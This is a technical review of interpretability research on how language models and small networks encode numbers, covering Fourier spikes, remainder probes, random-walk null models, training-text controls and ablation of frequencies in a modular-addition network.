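1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
2. However large Φ_T is required to be, there are embeddings that meet the requirement but on which no linear classifier beats 1/T by more than a chosen margin ε.

The first part follows from the identity. If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, and a probe that relies on differences between averages has nothing to use. This applies to probes fitted by logistic regression, but not to every possible cut. For example, 0, 2 and 4 could lie at −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 at 1, 1 and −2. Both classes then average 0, yet a cut at 0 puts four of the six numbers on the correct side. Logistic regression would not produce that cut, because its best weights are zero when the averages are equal.

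The second part extends the one-coordinate construction for period 2 to any T:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is the whole part of n/T. With K = N/T, the average for remainder r is Ar + B(K − 1)/2. The B term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the differences between averages. It follows that

S_B = A²(T² − 1)/12 and S_W = B²(K² − 1)/12.

A alone sets the power at the harmonics, and B alone sets the spread within each class.

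If B is larger than (T − 1)A, the numbers lie along the line in counting order, and their remainders repeat the cycle 0, 1, …, T − 1. A linear classifier with T classes can cut a line into at most T intervals, each with one label. Every complete cycle inside an interval contains exactly one number with the interval's label, and each of the T − 1 cuts can add at most one extra correct answer. The accuracy is therefore at most 1/T + (T − 1)/N. The table compares two values of B for T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 1.

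| Quantity | B = 0.001 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at harmonics of period 10 | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.0008 | 83,325 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | At most 10.9% |

### Power without a peak

With B = 10, the embedding in the table is e(n) = n, the number line. Its power falls smoothly from the lowest frequency to N/4 at frequency 1/2, so it arguably has no Fourier spike. The construction with T = 2, A = 1 and B = 2 is also the number line, so it has power at period 2, which is what the theorem concerns, but no peak there for a researcher to see in the spectrum.

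Lowering B from 2 to 1.2 produces a peak at frequency 1/2, with 2.8 times the power of the neighbouring frequencies, and the even and odd numbers still alternate along the line. For T = 10, the peaks are weaker, with the power at each harmonic at most 1.23 times that of its neighbours as long as B is above 9A, which guarantees counting order.

In a more realistic example, noise leaves a probe barely able to use a tall spike. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at frequency 1/2 is about 41 times the average elsewhere. But thresholding the coordinate at zero gives the right parity for only 58% of the numbers, a kappa of 16%. The Fourier transform combines the values from all 1,000 numbers, while a probe classifies each number from its own vector alone.

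Embeddings have many dimensions, so the direction of the spread matters too. Fu and colleagues measure the best separation along any single direction as λ_max(S_W⁻¹S_B), the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. They prove that it lies between

Φ_T / (N·(T − 1)·λ_max(S_W)) and Φ_T / (N·λ_min(S_W)),

where λ_max(S_W) and λ_min(S_W) are the largest and smallest variances within classes along any direction. If these two are very different, the same Fourier power can go with good or terrible separation, depending on whether the periodic signal lies along a quiet direction or a noisy one. The formula requires S_W to be invertible. With 1,000 numbers in 1,024 dimensions it is not, so the embeddings must first be projected to fewer dimensions.

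### Three architectures trained on the same text

Fu and colleagues compared their transformer and LSTM with Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network that updates its memory with a linear rule. They trained all three, each with 12 layers and 1,024-dimensional embeddings, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. All three developed Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

| Model | Kappa at T = 2 | Kappa at T = 10 | Accuracy at T = 10 |
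|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% | 80% |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance | About 10% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% | 45% |

The LSTM has more power than the transformer at the harmonics of period 10, but its best class separation is about 100 times smaller. Its largest within-class variance is 8,569 times its smallest, and noise in the high-variance directions hides the periodic signal. Its spectrum closely resembles the spectrum of how often each number appears in the training text, so the embeddings may encode little more than how common each number is.

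The choice of optimizer does not explain the gap. The LSTM was trained with AdamW, while the transformer and Gated DeltaNet scores in the table come from models trained with Muon. When trained with AdamW, the transformer still had a kappa of 72% at T = 10, and Gated DeltaNet had 70%. An LSTM with four layers did no better than the one with twelve.

Giving the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, sharply cut the ratio of largest to smallest within-class variance, to 1,048. The LSTM's embeddings became decodable, though less so than the transformer's. An LSTM's recurrence therefore does not prevent it from learning separable remainders. The transformer has residual connections as standard, so part of its advantage over the plain LSTM may come from them and not from attention. Fu and colleagues also found that some changes to the training text lowered kappa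 but left the spikes in place.

### The criticism of earlier studies

Fu and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to infer modular structure from Fourier spectra. They name the work of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113 and a 2024 study of addition in pretrained language models by Tianyi Zhou and others. They are partly criticizing their own work, since all four of the 2024 study's authors also wrote the new paper.

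The criticism of spectra is valid, but both studies also removed Fourier components from a model and measured the effect on its answers. This is stronger evidence that the model uses those components than any probe could provide.

A remainder probe would also have been the wrong test for the modulo-113 network. The theorem applies only when T divides N, and 113 is prime, so the only possible period above 1 is 113. Each class would contain a single number, leaving none to hold out for testing. The network's method depends on the positions of numbers on its circles, not on clusters of numbers with the same remainder.

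### Decimal digits in language models

Levy and Geva studied digits because of the mistakes language models make. They asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers and found that most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. A model that stored only a number's size, with some noise, would more often miss by 1 or 2.

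They then trained circular probes on the hidden vectors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for numbers up to 2,000, using 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. Each digit had its own probe, and a number counted as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated this in different bases and averaged the accuracy over layers from the third onwards. The last column below gives the accuracy each digit would need to produce the whole-number accuracy if all digits were equally hard and their errors were independent.

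| Base | Digits | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Implied accuracy per digit, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 85% |
| 3 | 7 | 6% | 2% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 92% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 98% |
| 11 | 4 | 8% | 12% | 53% |

The comparison between bases 10 and 11 is the most convincing, because both need four digits. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because all eleven probes must be right, so a score of 16% does not mean that individual bits are unreadable. Some bits should be easy to read even without a binary code, since the last decimal digit determines the lowest bit and the number's rough size usually determines the highest ones.

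The result for Llama is more surprising than the one for Mistral because Llama has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999 and must learn which numbers share a digit. Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so its tokenizer supplies the decimal structure. A single circular probe for the whole number, equivalent to using base 2,000, was right in about 1% of cases or fewer.

### Probes that match the code

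Earlier probes of numerical value suggested that language models store numbers only roughly. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui used linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from hidden vectors. The predictions tracked the true values but, as other researchers have pointed out, were seldom exact.

A linear code for a number's logarithm would have to be extremely precise to give exact values. On a base-2 scale, the numbers from 1 to 999 span about 10 units, and a probe must be accurate to within 0.001 to tell 700 from 701. On a circle of period 10, the same two numbers are 36 degrees apart. This circle gives only the last digit, but circles with other periods can supply the remaining information.

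Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built this idea into a probe for token embeddings. An ordinary classifier cannot work here because each number has only one embedding. If 42 is in the test set, the classifier has no training example of 42 and no way to learn its weights. Their probe gets around this as follows:

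1. Give every number from 0 to 999 a fixed code, made of sines and cosines at many frequencies.
2. Learn one matrix that maps embeddings to 100 dimensions and another that maps the codes to the same space.
3. For a new embedding, choose the number whose mapped code has the largest dot product with the mapped embedding.

The second matrix applies to every code, so the probe can compute where 42 should lie even if its embedding was not in the training data. Kadlčík and colleagues repeatedly trained the probe on 95% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, making it choose among all 1,000. On Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. With random vectors, or with the real embeddings shuffled among the numbers, accuracy was zero.

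They also tested a probe that used each number's binary digits instead of waves, along with regressions on the number and its logarithm. The wave-based probe consistently did better than all three. The binary comparison matters most for distinguishing bitwise from periodic structure, since the two probes differ only in how they encode the number. Its result suggests that these embeddings are closer to a wave representation than to a binary one.

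*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to hidden vectors and let the probe learn each wave's frequency, height and starting point. The study used numbers in ordinary text, such as times, recipes and medical measurements, and kept the test numbers out of training. Across six models, the two wave-based probes were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% in most. The lower accuracies were mainly in the first and last layers.

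The probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained only on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text. High accuracy on held-out numbers therefore does not guarantee that a probe will work in a different setting.

A generic tool can badly underestimate what a vector contains. Llama splits long numbers into several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover the earlier tokens from the vector at the last one. The wave-based probe recovered the token immediately before the last with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a method that translates hidden vectors into the model's own next-token predictions, reached only about 50%, a result that suggested the model had discarded much of the information.

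### When a probe fails

A probe may fail only because the researcher assumed the wrong shape for how the embeddings encode numbers. The wave-based probe of Kadlčík and colleagues did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings have little of the usual wave pattern. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Its embeddings must encode the numbers' values somehow, because they are its only source of information about the input tokens.

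*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes an experiment designed to produce a similar failure. The experiment trains a transformer on modular arithmetic with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The model got about 95% of unseen problems right, but a linear probe on the same hidden vectors got only about 20% right, and the embeddings had no visible circle. In the training runs where a circular pattern did appear, the linear probe succeeded too. A linear output layer may therefore be part of the reason so many models have linearly readable remainders, and a model with a different output layer need not have them.

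### When a probe succeeds

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained probes to read the correct hundreds digit of a sum, regardless of the model's answer, and the best ones were over 90% accurate. The model answered half of the test problems incorrectly, so even if the best probes made no errors on the other half, they must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of the problems the model got wrong.

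Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. By layer 5, MLP probes could read the individual digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers. If the probes were adding, they should have succeeded as soon as the operands were available. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later vectors probably contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer. The probes learn to clean up this information, but the model does not fully use it.

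Changing a vector along the directions that a probe reads is a better test of whether the model uses them. At layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva reversed the sign of a number's two coordinates on one digit's circle, which should add 5 to that digit mod 10. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", for example, doing this for the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low success rate suggests that the model also stores the digits elsewhere, or has already passed them on by layer 3.

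Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings that their probe had misread in Llama 3 1B until the probe read them correctly. The model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and its error rate on multiplications fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment covered only four tokens, but it links the pattern that the probe detects to the model's arithmetic.

Štefánik and colleagues also shifted hidden vectors towards ones that their probe would decode as the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of a model's multiplication errors and up to 42% of its division errors, which suggests that later layers respond to the wave pattern. However, they had to supply the correct answers and choose the best strength of shift for each layer, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found the answers without help.

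## Null models and training controls

A periodic pattern in a network's embeddings can have sources other than learned arithmetic. PCA turns many smooth sequences into waves, and the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text also vary periodically. Researchers use a null model, meaning data or a network without the claimed structure, to estimate how much of a pattern these other sources would produce. In training controls, they change the training data or the task and check which patterns disappear.

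### Waves from a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

They had in mind plots of a network's weights over the course of training, but t could equally be a number and xₜ its embedding. Nothing in the walk repeats. Yet with n steps in a space of many more than n dimensions, the score of point t on component k is

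zₖ(t) = √(2λₖ/n) · cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²). The first component traces half a cosine wave and has 61% of the variance. The second traces a full cycle and has 15%, and the third traces one and a half cycles and has 7%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The distribution of the steps hardly matters, as long as they average zero and vary in enough directions.

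PCA of a high-dimensional random walk produces cosine waves because of how the dot products between its points are structured. In many dimensions, independent steps are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of two points depends only on how many steps they share. The matrix of these dot products is the inverse of a matrix that takes second differences along the sequence. Taking second differences of a cosine gives the same cosine rescaled, so cosines are the eigenvectors of both matrices. Slow waves have the smallest second differences, so inverting the matrix gives them the largest variances.

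Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. For the first two components, the curve is an arc of a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The second wave has half the amplitude of the first, so the arc is twice as wide as it is tall, the same proportions as a half circle.

Random walks are only one example of data whose principal components can look like waves. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn found waves in the components of signals that are smooth or shifted relative to each other. Dyer and Kording (2023), commenting on that paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn that very different datasets can have similar components, so the components are weak evidence of where the data came from.

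Shifts produce waves in a slightly different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

aᵢ·z(t) + aᵢ·τᵢ·z′(t),

so PCA finds the bump and its slope as if they were separate signals. In a simulation in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, random time shifts alone made the first two components form a horseshoe. Number embeddings could do the same if each dimension had a similar bump centred on a different number.

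This problem has misled interpretability researchers too. In *The purposeful drunkard*, one describes finding a component that grew with layer depth and another that peaked in the middle layers, and later realising that a random walk produces the same pattern.

### Applying the signature to LCG embeddings

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) recognizes phantom oscillations by a pattern in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. Tao and colleagues do not test their LCG models for this pattern, so the comparison below is an inference from their plots, not a result they report.

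In the model for modulus 2048, the first principal component separates even numbers from odd. This alternation is the highest-frequency pattern possible over the whole numbers. In a random walk over 2,048 numbers, it would be the last component, with less than a millionth of the variance of the walk's first. Smoothness in counting order therefore cannot explain the parity split or the clusters mod 4 on the model's next two components.

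The half circle in the model for unseen moduli, by contrast, has the same shape as a random walk's first two principal components, so it could come from smoothness alone. One check would be to look for the third component, which in a random walk has one and a half cycles and about a ninth of the first component's variance.

If the numbers formed a smooth closed loop in counting order, the strongest frequencies would be 1, 2 and 3. The circles in modular addition do not match this signature, since the lowest key frequency in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied is 14.

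### The helix of proton numbers

Kitouni and colleagues had to rule out phantom oscillations when they studied networks they had trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The networks took two tokens as input, the number of protons (1 to 118) and the number of neutrons (0 to 178). The proton-number embeddings form a helix when projected onto the first three principal components, and the third component separates even numbers from odd ones.

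Their first argument is that the components matter for performance. They kept only the first few components of a layer, set the rest to zero and ran the remaining layers as usual. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together. But this would also happen with a phantom oscillation, because the top components of a smooth curve contain information about position along the curve, and binding energy depends largely on the size of the nucleus. The test shows that the components are informative, but not whether the waves have any meaning beyond order.

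The second argument is that the structure is richer than noise would produce. This argument works well for parity, because in a random walk over 118 numbers the alternating component would have about 0.02% of the first component's variance and would not be third. It is weaker for the helix, because the first three components of a random walk also trace a twisted curve, with half a cycle on the first, one on the second and one and a half on the third. In a true helix, one component rises steadily while the other two share a frequency and are a quarter of a cycle apart. Kitouni and colleagues got a good fit to a helix, but they fitted only the part of the plot that looked most like one.

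Better evidence for the helix is that it appeared only when the networks learned to predict binding energy. Networks that learned other tasks often put the numbers at least partly in order without producing a helix. If smooth order were enough, the helix should have appeared more widely. Stretching the fitted helix also shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions, so its shape affects the output.

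To measure parity without relying on a plot, Kitouni and colleagues used the ratio

R = 2·d(even, odd) / (d(even, even) + d(odd, odd)),

where d is the average distance between embeddings in the two groups. A smooth sequence scores close to 1, because even and odd numbers are mixed evenly along it. Networks with higher ratios made smaller errors on unseen nuclei. However, each point in that comparison groups networks with the same amount of training data, and more data could improve both the ratio and the predictions.

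### Choosing a null model

Four null models are common or easy to build, and each removes something different.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Architecture and tokenizer | Everything learned | Almost any effect of training beats it |
| Shuffled token order | The trained vectors | All order, including smoothness | Smooth data beats it at low frequencies |
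| Smooth surrogates | Similarity between neighbours | Sharp periodic peaks | Depends on the model of smoothness |
| New random seeds | Task and training data | Accidents of one training run | Artefacts can recur in every run |

Untrained embeddings are independent random vectors, so their Fourier spectrum is nearly flat. With 1,024 dimensions, the power typically varies by only about 3% between frequencies. A peak above this level shows that training changed the embeddings, but not that the network learned arithmetic. Comparison with untrained weights is more informative for attention, because the mask and the position encoding can produce patterns before any training.

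Shuffling randomly reassigns the trained embeddings to the numbers and repeats the analysis. A random walk over 1,000 numbers has no repeating structure, but its expected power at frequency k/1000 is proportional to 1/sin²(πk/1000), while shuffling spreads the same total power evenly over all frequencies. The walk's power therefore exceeds the shuffled level at the 17 lowest frequencies, by a factor of about 300 at the lowest. At high frequencies, the test is too strict. The walk's power at period 10 is only 3% of the shuffled level, so a real spike there could be ten times as high as its neighbours and still fall below that level.

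A smooth surrogate keeps the similarity between neighbouring numbers and so gives each frequency a suitable baseline. The simplest version uses a first-order autoregressive model:

1. Estimate the correlation φ between the embeddings of consecutive numbers.
2. Generate artificial embeddings with the rule e(n + 1) = φ·e(n) + noise.
3. Compute the spectrum or principal components of many such sets.
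4. Measure how far the tallest peak in each set rises above the average surrogate spectrum, and compare the real embeddings with these heights.

Using the tallest peak in step 4 allows for the fact that the analyst searched many frequencies. The expected power of a surrogate at frequency ν is roughly proportional to

1 / (1 + φ² − 2φ·cos(2πν)).

The surrogate is a random walk when φ = 1 and a set of independent vectors when φ = 0. When φ is between 0 and 1, it is a random walk with a pull towards the origin, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed.

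Real periodic structure can distort the estimate of φ. If the embeddings split strongly by parity, consecutive numbers have dissimilar embeddings and φ is negative. The surrogates then have their highest power at period 2 and could hide the parity pattern. Removing suspected spikes before estimating φ avoids this.

Retraining from new random weights tests whether the data and the task determine the pattern. A pattern that recurs across seeds is not necessarily meaningful, because smooth embeddings produce the same waves every time. Networks that add modulo 113 rely on different key frequencies from one seed to the next, so a pattern that varies can still be meaningful.

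### Periodic patterns in number counts

None of these null models accounts for periodic patterns in the training text. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in their text and took the Fourier spectrum of the counts alone. The spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, like the spectra of language models' number embeddings, but a linear probe on the counts predicted remainders no better than chance.

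The likely reason is that people favour round numbers. Suppose every multiple of 10 occurs more often than other numbers, by the same amount. The spectrum then has equal peaks at the frequencies 1/10, 2/10 and so on up to 9/10, which correspond to periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. A preference for multiples of 10 therefore produces all three familiar spikes. A probe could use these counts only to separate multiples of 10 from other numbers, which limits its kappa to 11% at T = 10. Real counts also depend on a number's size and on habits such as writing prices, which makes the probe's task harder.

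A language model has to learn how often each number appears, because it must assign higher probabilities to common numbers. In Fu and colleagues' models, the embedding matrix also scores the possible outputs, so information about how common a number is can pass directly into that number's embedding. A spike at period 10 in a language model may therefore reflect little more than how common round numbers are.

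### Training on altered text

To find out what produces the spikes and what makes remainders decodable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. There were four types of alteration:

- **Isolate-k** divides each sequence into segments with at most k number tokens and blocks attention between segments. The text itself does not change.
- **Context Length** cuts each sequence into short windows that the model processes separately.
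- **Swap Numbers** leaves the words in place but replaces the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order.
- **Unigram Replace** draws every number at random, with the same overall frequencies as in the original text.

The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every alteration, but the accuracy of linear probes did not.

| Training text | Kappa at T = 10 |
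|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| Isolate-8 | 77.2% |
| Context Length 64 | 72.0% |
| Isolate-2 | 53.0% |
| Context Length 8 | 51.7% |
| Context Length 4 | 47.4% |
| Isolate-1 | 45.0% |
| Context Length 2 | 40.6% |
| Swap Numbers | 28.8% |
| Unigram Replace | Chance |

Unigram Replace is the most useful control for the spectrum. It replaces each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often numbers occur, so the only difference a model can learn between 370 and 371 is how often each appears. The spectrum still has spikes under this control, so spikes in a model trained on ordinary text are not evidence that it learned anything more than how often each number appears. Decodable remainders are stronger evidence because they disappear under this control.

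The other rows show that decodable remainders have more than one source. With Isolate-1, a model can learn about a number only from the surrounding words, and with Swap Numbers only from its neighbouring numbers. Either source alone gives a kappa well above chance but far below the original. Words appear to be the more important source, since even Context Length 2, in which each token has only one neighbour for context, gives a higher kappa than Swap Numbers.

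The alterations do not separate the sources perfectly. Blocking attention between numbers also cuts the model off from distant words, so some of the loss in Isolate-1 may come from the shorter context. Conversely, short windows often separate numbers from each other as well as from words.

To test whether the difference matters for arithmetic, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original and Unigram Replace models on addition with 6-digit and 9-digit numbers. The original learned much faster. This is consistent with decodable remainders helping, but they may not be the reason, because a model trained on random numbers also lacks every other kind of numerical knowledge, including which numbers are larger.

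### Circles from symmetry in text

Words that occur together can produce circles as well as spikes. Karkada and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this with a theory of word embeddings. Models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it, approximately factorise a matrix with the entries

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

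where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together. The main components of the embeddings are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix.

The theory assumes translation symmetry, meaning that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between words i and j along some scale, such as the number of months between April and June. If the scale wraps around, each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. Fourier modes are the eigenvectors of every such matrix.

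For example, suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The sine and cosine with one cycle a year each have eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The pattern that alternates from season to season has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. The first two components therefore place the seasons in order around a circle, even though the text contains no calculation with seasons.

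On a scale with two ends, such as historical years or a number line, the same reasoning gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance for both months and years. A random walk with a pull towards the origin has the same exponential pattern of similarities, so the components are again waves, and the slowest wave is the top component. The model has learned that nearby years occur in similar contexts, and the embeddings reflect this, but the waves don't show that it has a periodic code for years.

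The months also formed a circle in the right order even after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the matrix entries for pairs of months and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal and provide information about when in the year each month falls. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The same mechanism could explain why remainders stay partly decodable in Isolate-1, where numbers never interact with each other but still share contexts.

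The theory alone does not predict spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. If co-occurrence simply fades with distance, number embeddings should have slow waves and no special periods. Spikes would require an additional pattern, such as numbers ten apart tending to occur in similar contexts. Round numbers also break the symmetry, because 50 is much more common than 49 and people use it differently. The proofs cover only word embedding models, although the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. In a language model, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, which a theory with one fixed vector per word cannot explain.

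### Training only on addition

Training only on arithmetic removes the influence of ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition, with each token holding up to three digits. They compared adding numbers of up to nine digits, which need several tokens, with adding numbers where both inputs and the answer are below 1,000, so each fits in one token. They trained each version with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, and two seeds.

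Every model trained on 9-digit addition developed sharp peaks at the expected frequencies, and probes for the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. In models trained on 3-digit addition, the peaks varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. A circular probe for the last digit was right for 84% of held-out numbers after 9-digit training, compared with 11% after 3-digit training.

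The carry explains this result. To add 657,800 and 123,456, the model must add 800 and 456 and write 256, their sum modulo 1000. The carried 1 makes the first token of the answer 657 + 123 + 1 = 781. Each output token therefore requires addition modulo 1000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1000. In the 3-digit task, no sum reaches 1,000, so none wraps around. The examples would be identical if the task were addition modulo 1111, and a number line would be enough to solve it.

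The two tasks also differ in the amount of data. There are only about 500,000 different 3-digit problems, and the models saw each roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW, one of the two seeds suddenly began to generalise partway through training, while the other never did. Some of the structure may therefore be missing because the model failed to learn the task.

A further control keeps the range of numbers fixed and changes the tokenizer. Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition either with three digits per token or with most numbers as single tokens. Only the three-digit tokenizer produced the spikes and decodable remainders. This supports the carry explanation, although the single-token version, with a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, also gives the model far fewer examples of each token.

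### Base 16 and linear congruential generators

If the carry produces the periods, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition in three bases. Probes perfectly recovered the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and those mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. Because the periods changed with the base, smoothness and the popularity of round numbers can't explain them in these models. In base 16, however, the spectral peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and probes stayed at chance, even for parity.

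Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the factors of the base. Addition mod 10 splits into separate problems mod 2 and mod 5, and addition mod 15 into problems mod 3 and mod 5. Addition mod 16 does not split into independent parts, because 2 is the only prime factor of 16. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because addition mod 16 still contains the smaller problem of parity. The lowest bit of a sum depends only on the lowest bits of the two numbers, in base 16 as in base 10.

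The result is also hard to reconcile with the models that Tao and colleagues trained on LCGs with modulus 2048 = 2¹¹. This modulus also has only one prime factor, yet parity dominates the embeddings. The tasks differ in two ways that could explain the contrast, although neither paper makes this comparison.

First, partial knowledge is more useful in an LCG sequence than in an addition problem. A model can copy the low bits from earlier in the sequence before it has enough context to compute the rest, so training rewards each bit separately. In an addition problem, both numbers are available from the start, so a model that can compute the whole sum doesn't need to find its lowest bit first.

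Second, an LCG multiplies as well as adds. Adding a number rotates a circle of any frequency, so all frequencies suit addition equally well. Multiplying by a changes the frequency. For the rule xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c mod m, a wave of frequency k/m in the next number is a wave of frequency ak/m in the current one. If k = 1 and m = 2048, the odd multipliers lead to 512 different circles, so a model cannot rely on just a few. Parity avoids this problem because an odd multiplier leaves the frequency 1/2 unchanged. The circle of period 4 also maps to itself, though some multipliers reverse its direction. An LCG with varying multipliers therefore favours periods that are small powers of two, unlike addition.

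This argument explains why LCG models learn bitwise structure, but not why the base-10 and base-16 models differ. The base-16 model may still use a periodic method despite its arbitrary peaks. It could add using circles with fractional periods, as networks do modulo 113, and a parity probe would miss these circles because they have no power at period 2.

The evidence for the two tasks also comes from different models and methods. Fu and colleagues ran linear probes on a model with about 300 million parameters, while Tao and colleagues used PCA and similarity maps on a model with one layer and one attention head. Training the same architecture on both tasks with modulus 2048 and running the same probes on each would show whether the contrast comes from the tasks or from how researchers measured it.

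## Ablation and patching experiments

An intervention tests whether a network uses the remainders detected in it with spectra, projections or probes. The researcher changes one part of the network during a run and measures how the predictions change. Ablation removes or overwrites the part. Patching replaces its activation with one from the same network's run on a different input.

### Choosing the replacement

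Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of a part S on an input x as

effect = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced),

where M is any performance score, such as the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. They call a part necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything else is replaced. The replacement determines what the experiment tests.

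| Intervention | Replacement | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Zero in every dimension | Does the model need this part at all? |
| Mean replacement | The part's average over many inputs | Does the model need the part to vary with the input? |
| Keeping only the claimed part | Zeros or averages everywhere else | Is the part enough by itself? |
| Patching | The part's activation on another input | What information does the part carry? |

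Researchers often prefer to replace ablated activations with their mean rather than zero because this keeps them closer to their usual values. This makes little difference when numbers are arranged in a circle, because the average of evenly spaced points is the centre, where no number lies. Patching in another number's position keeps the activation on the circle and lets researchers predict a specific error. If a network adds on the circle and the patch turns a 3 into a 5, its answer should rise by 2.

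### Removing frequencies from a modular-addition network

Nanda and colleagues ran most of their frequency ablations on the output scores of the network that adds modulo 113. For each candidate answer, the scores for all 12,769 input pairs (a, b) form a 113 × 113 grid, which a two-dimensional Fourier transform breaks into waves in a and b. The researchers set some of these waves to zero, transformed back and measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

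Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing all five brought performance down to chance, and removing everything else slightly improved it. (The paper describes the unused frequencies as the other 95%, but 51 out of 56 is 91%.)

Other tests changed the network at earlier stages:

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
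| None | 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 7.2 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Rebuild the output scores from five cosines | 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 5.5 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
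| Zero the attention heads | 24.3 |

The ten directions carry the sine and cosine that the output weights use at each key frequency. Removing them makes the network perform worse than a uniform guess, which means it assigns high probability to wrong answers.

The strictest test of the trigonometric account is to rebuild the model's scores from it. Nanda and colleagues replaced the score of every answer, about 1.4 million scores in all, with a weighted sum of its five cosines. The loss fell, even though the sum used only five fitted weights.

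The improvement is tiny. The original loss is already too low for the network to have made any mistakes on the test pairs. If all the wrong answers had equal scores, the right answer would score about 20 higher, and raising this margin by 1.6 would account for the whole drop in loss from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 · 10⁻⁸. The result shows that the discarded components do not help on unseen pairs, which fits the idea that they are left over from memorisation.

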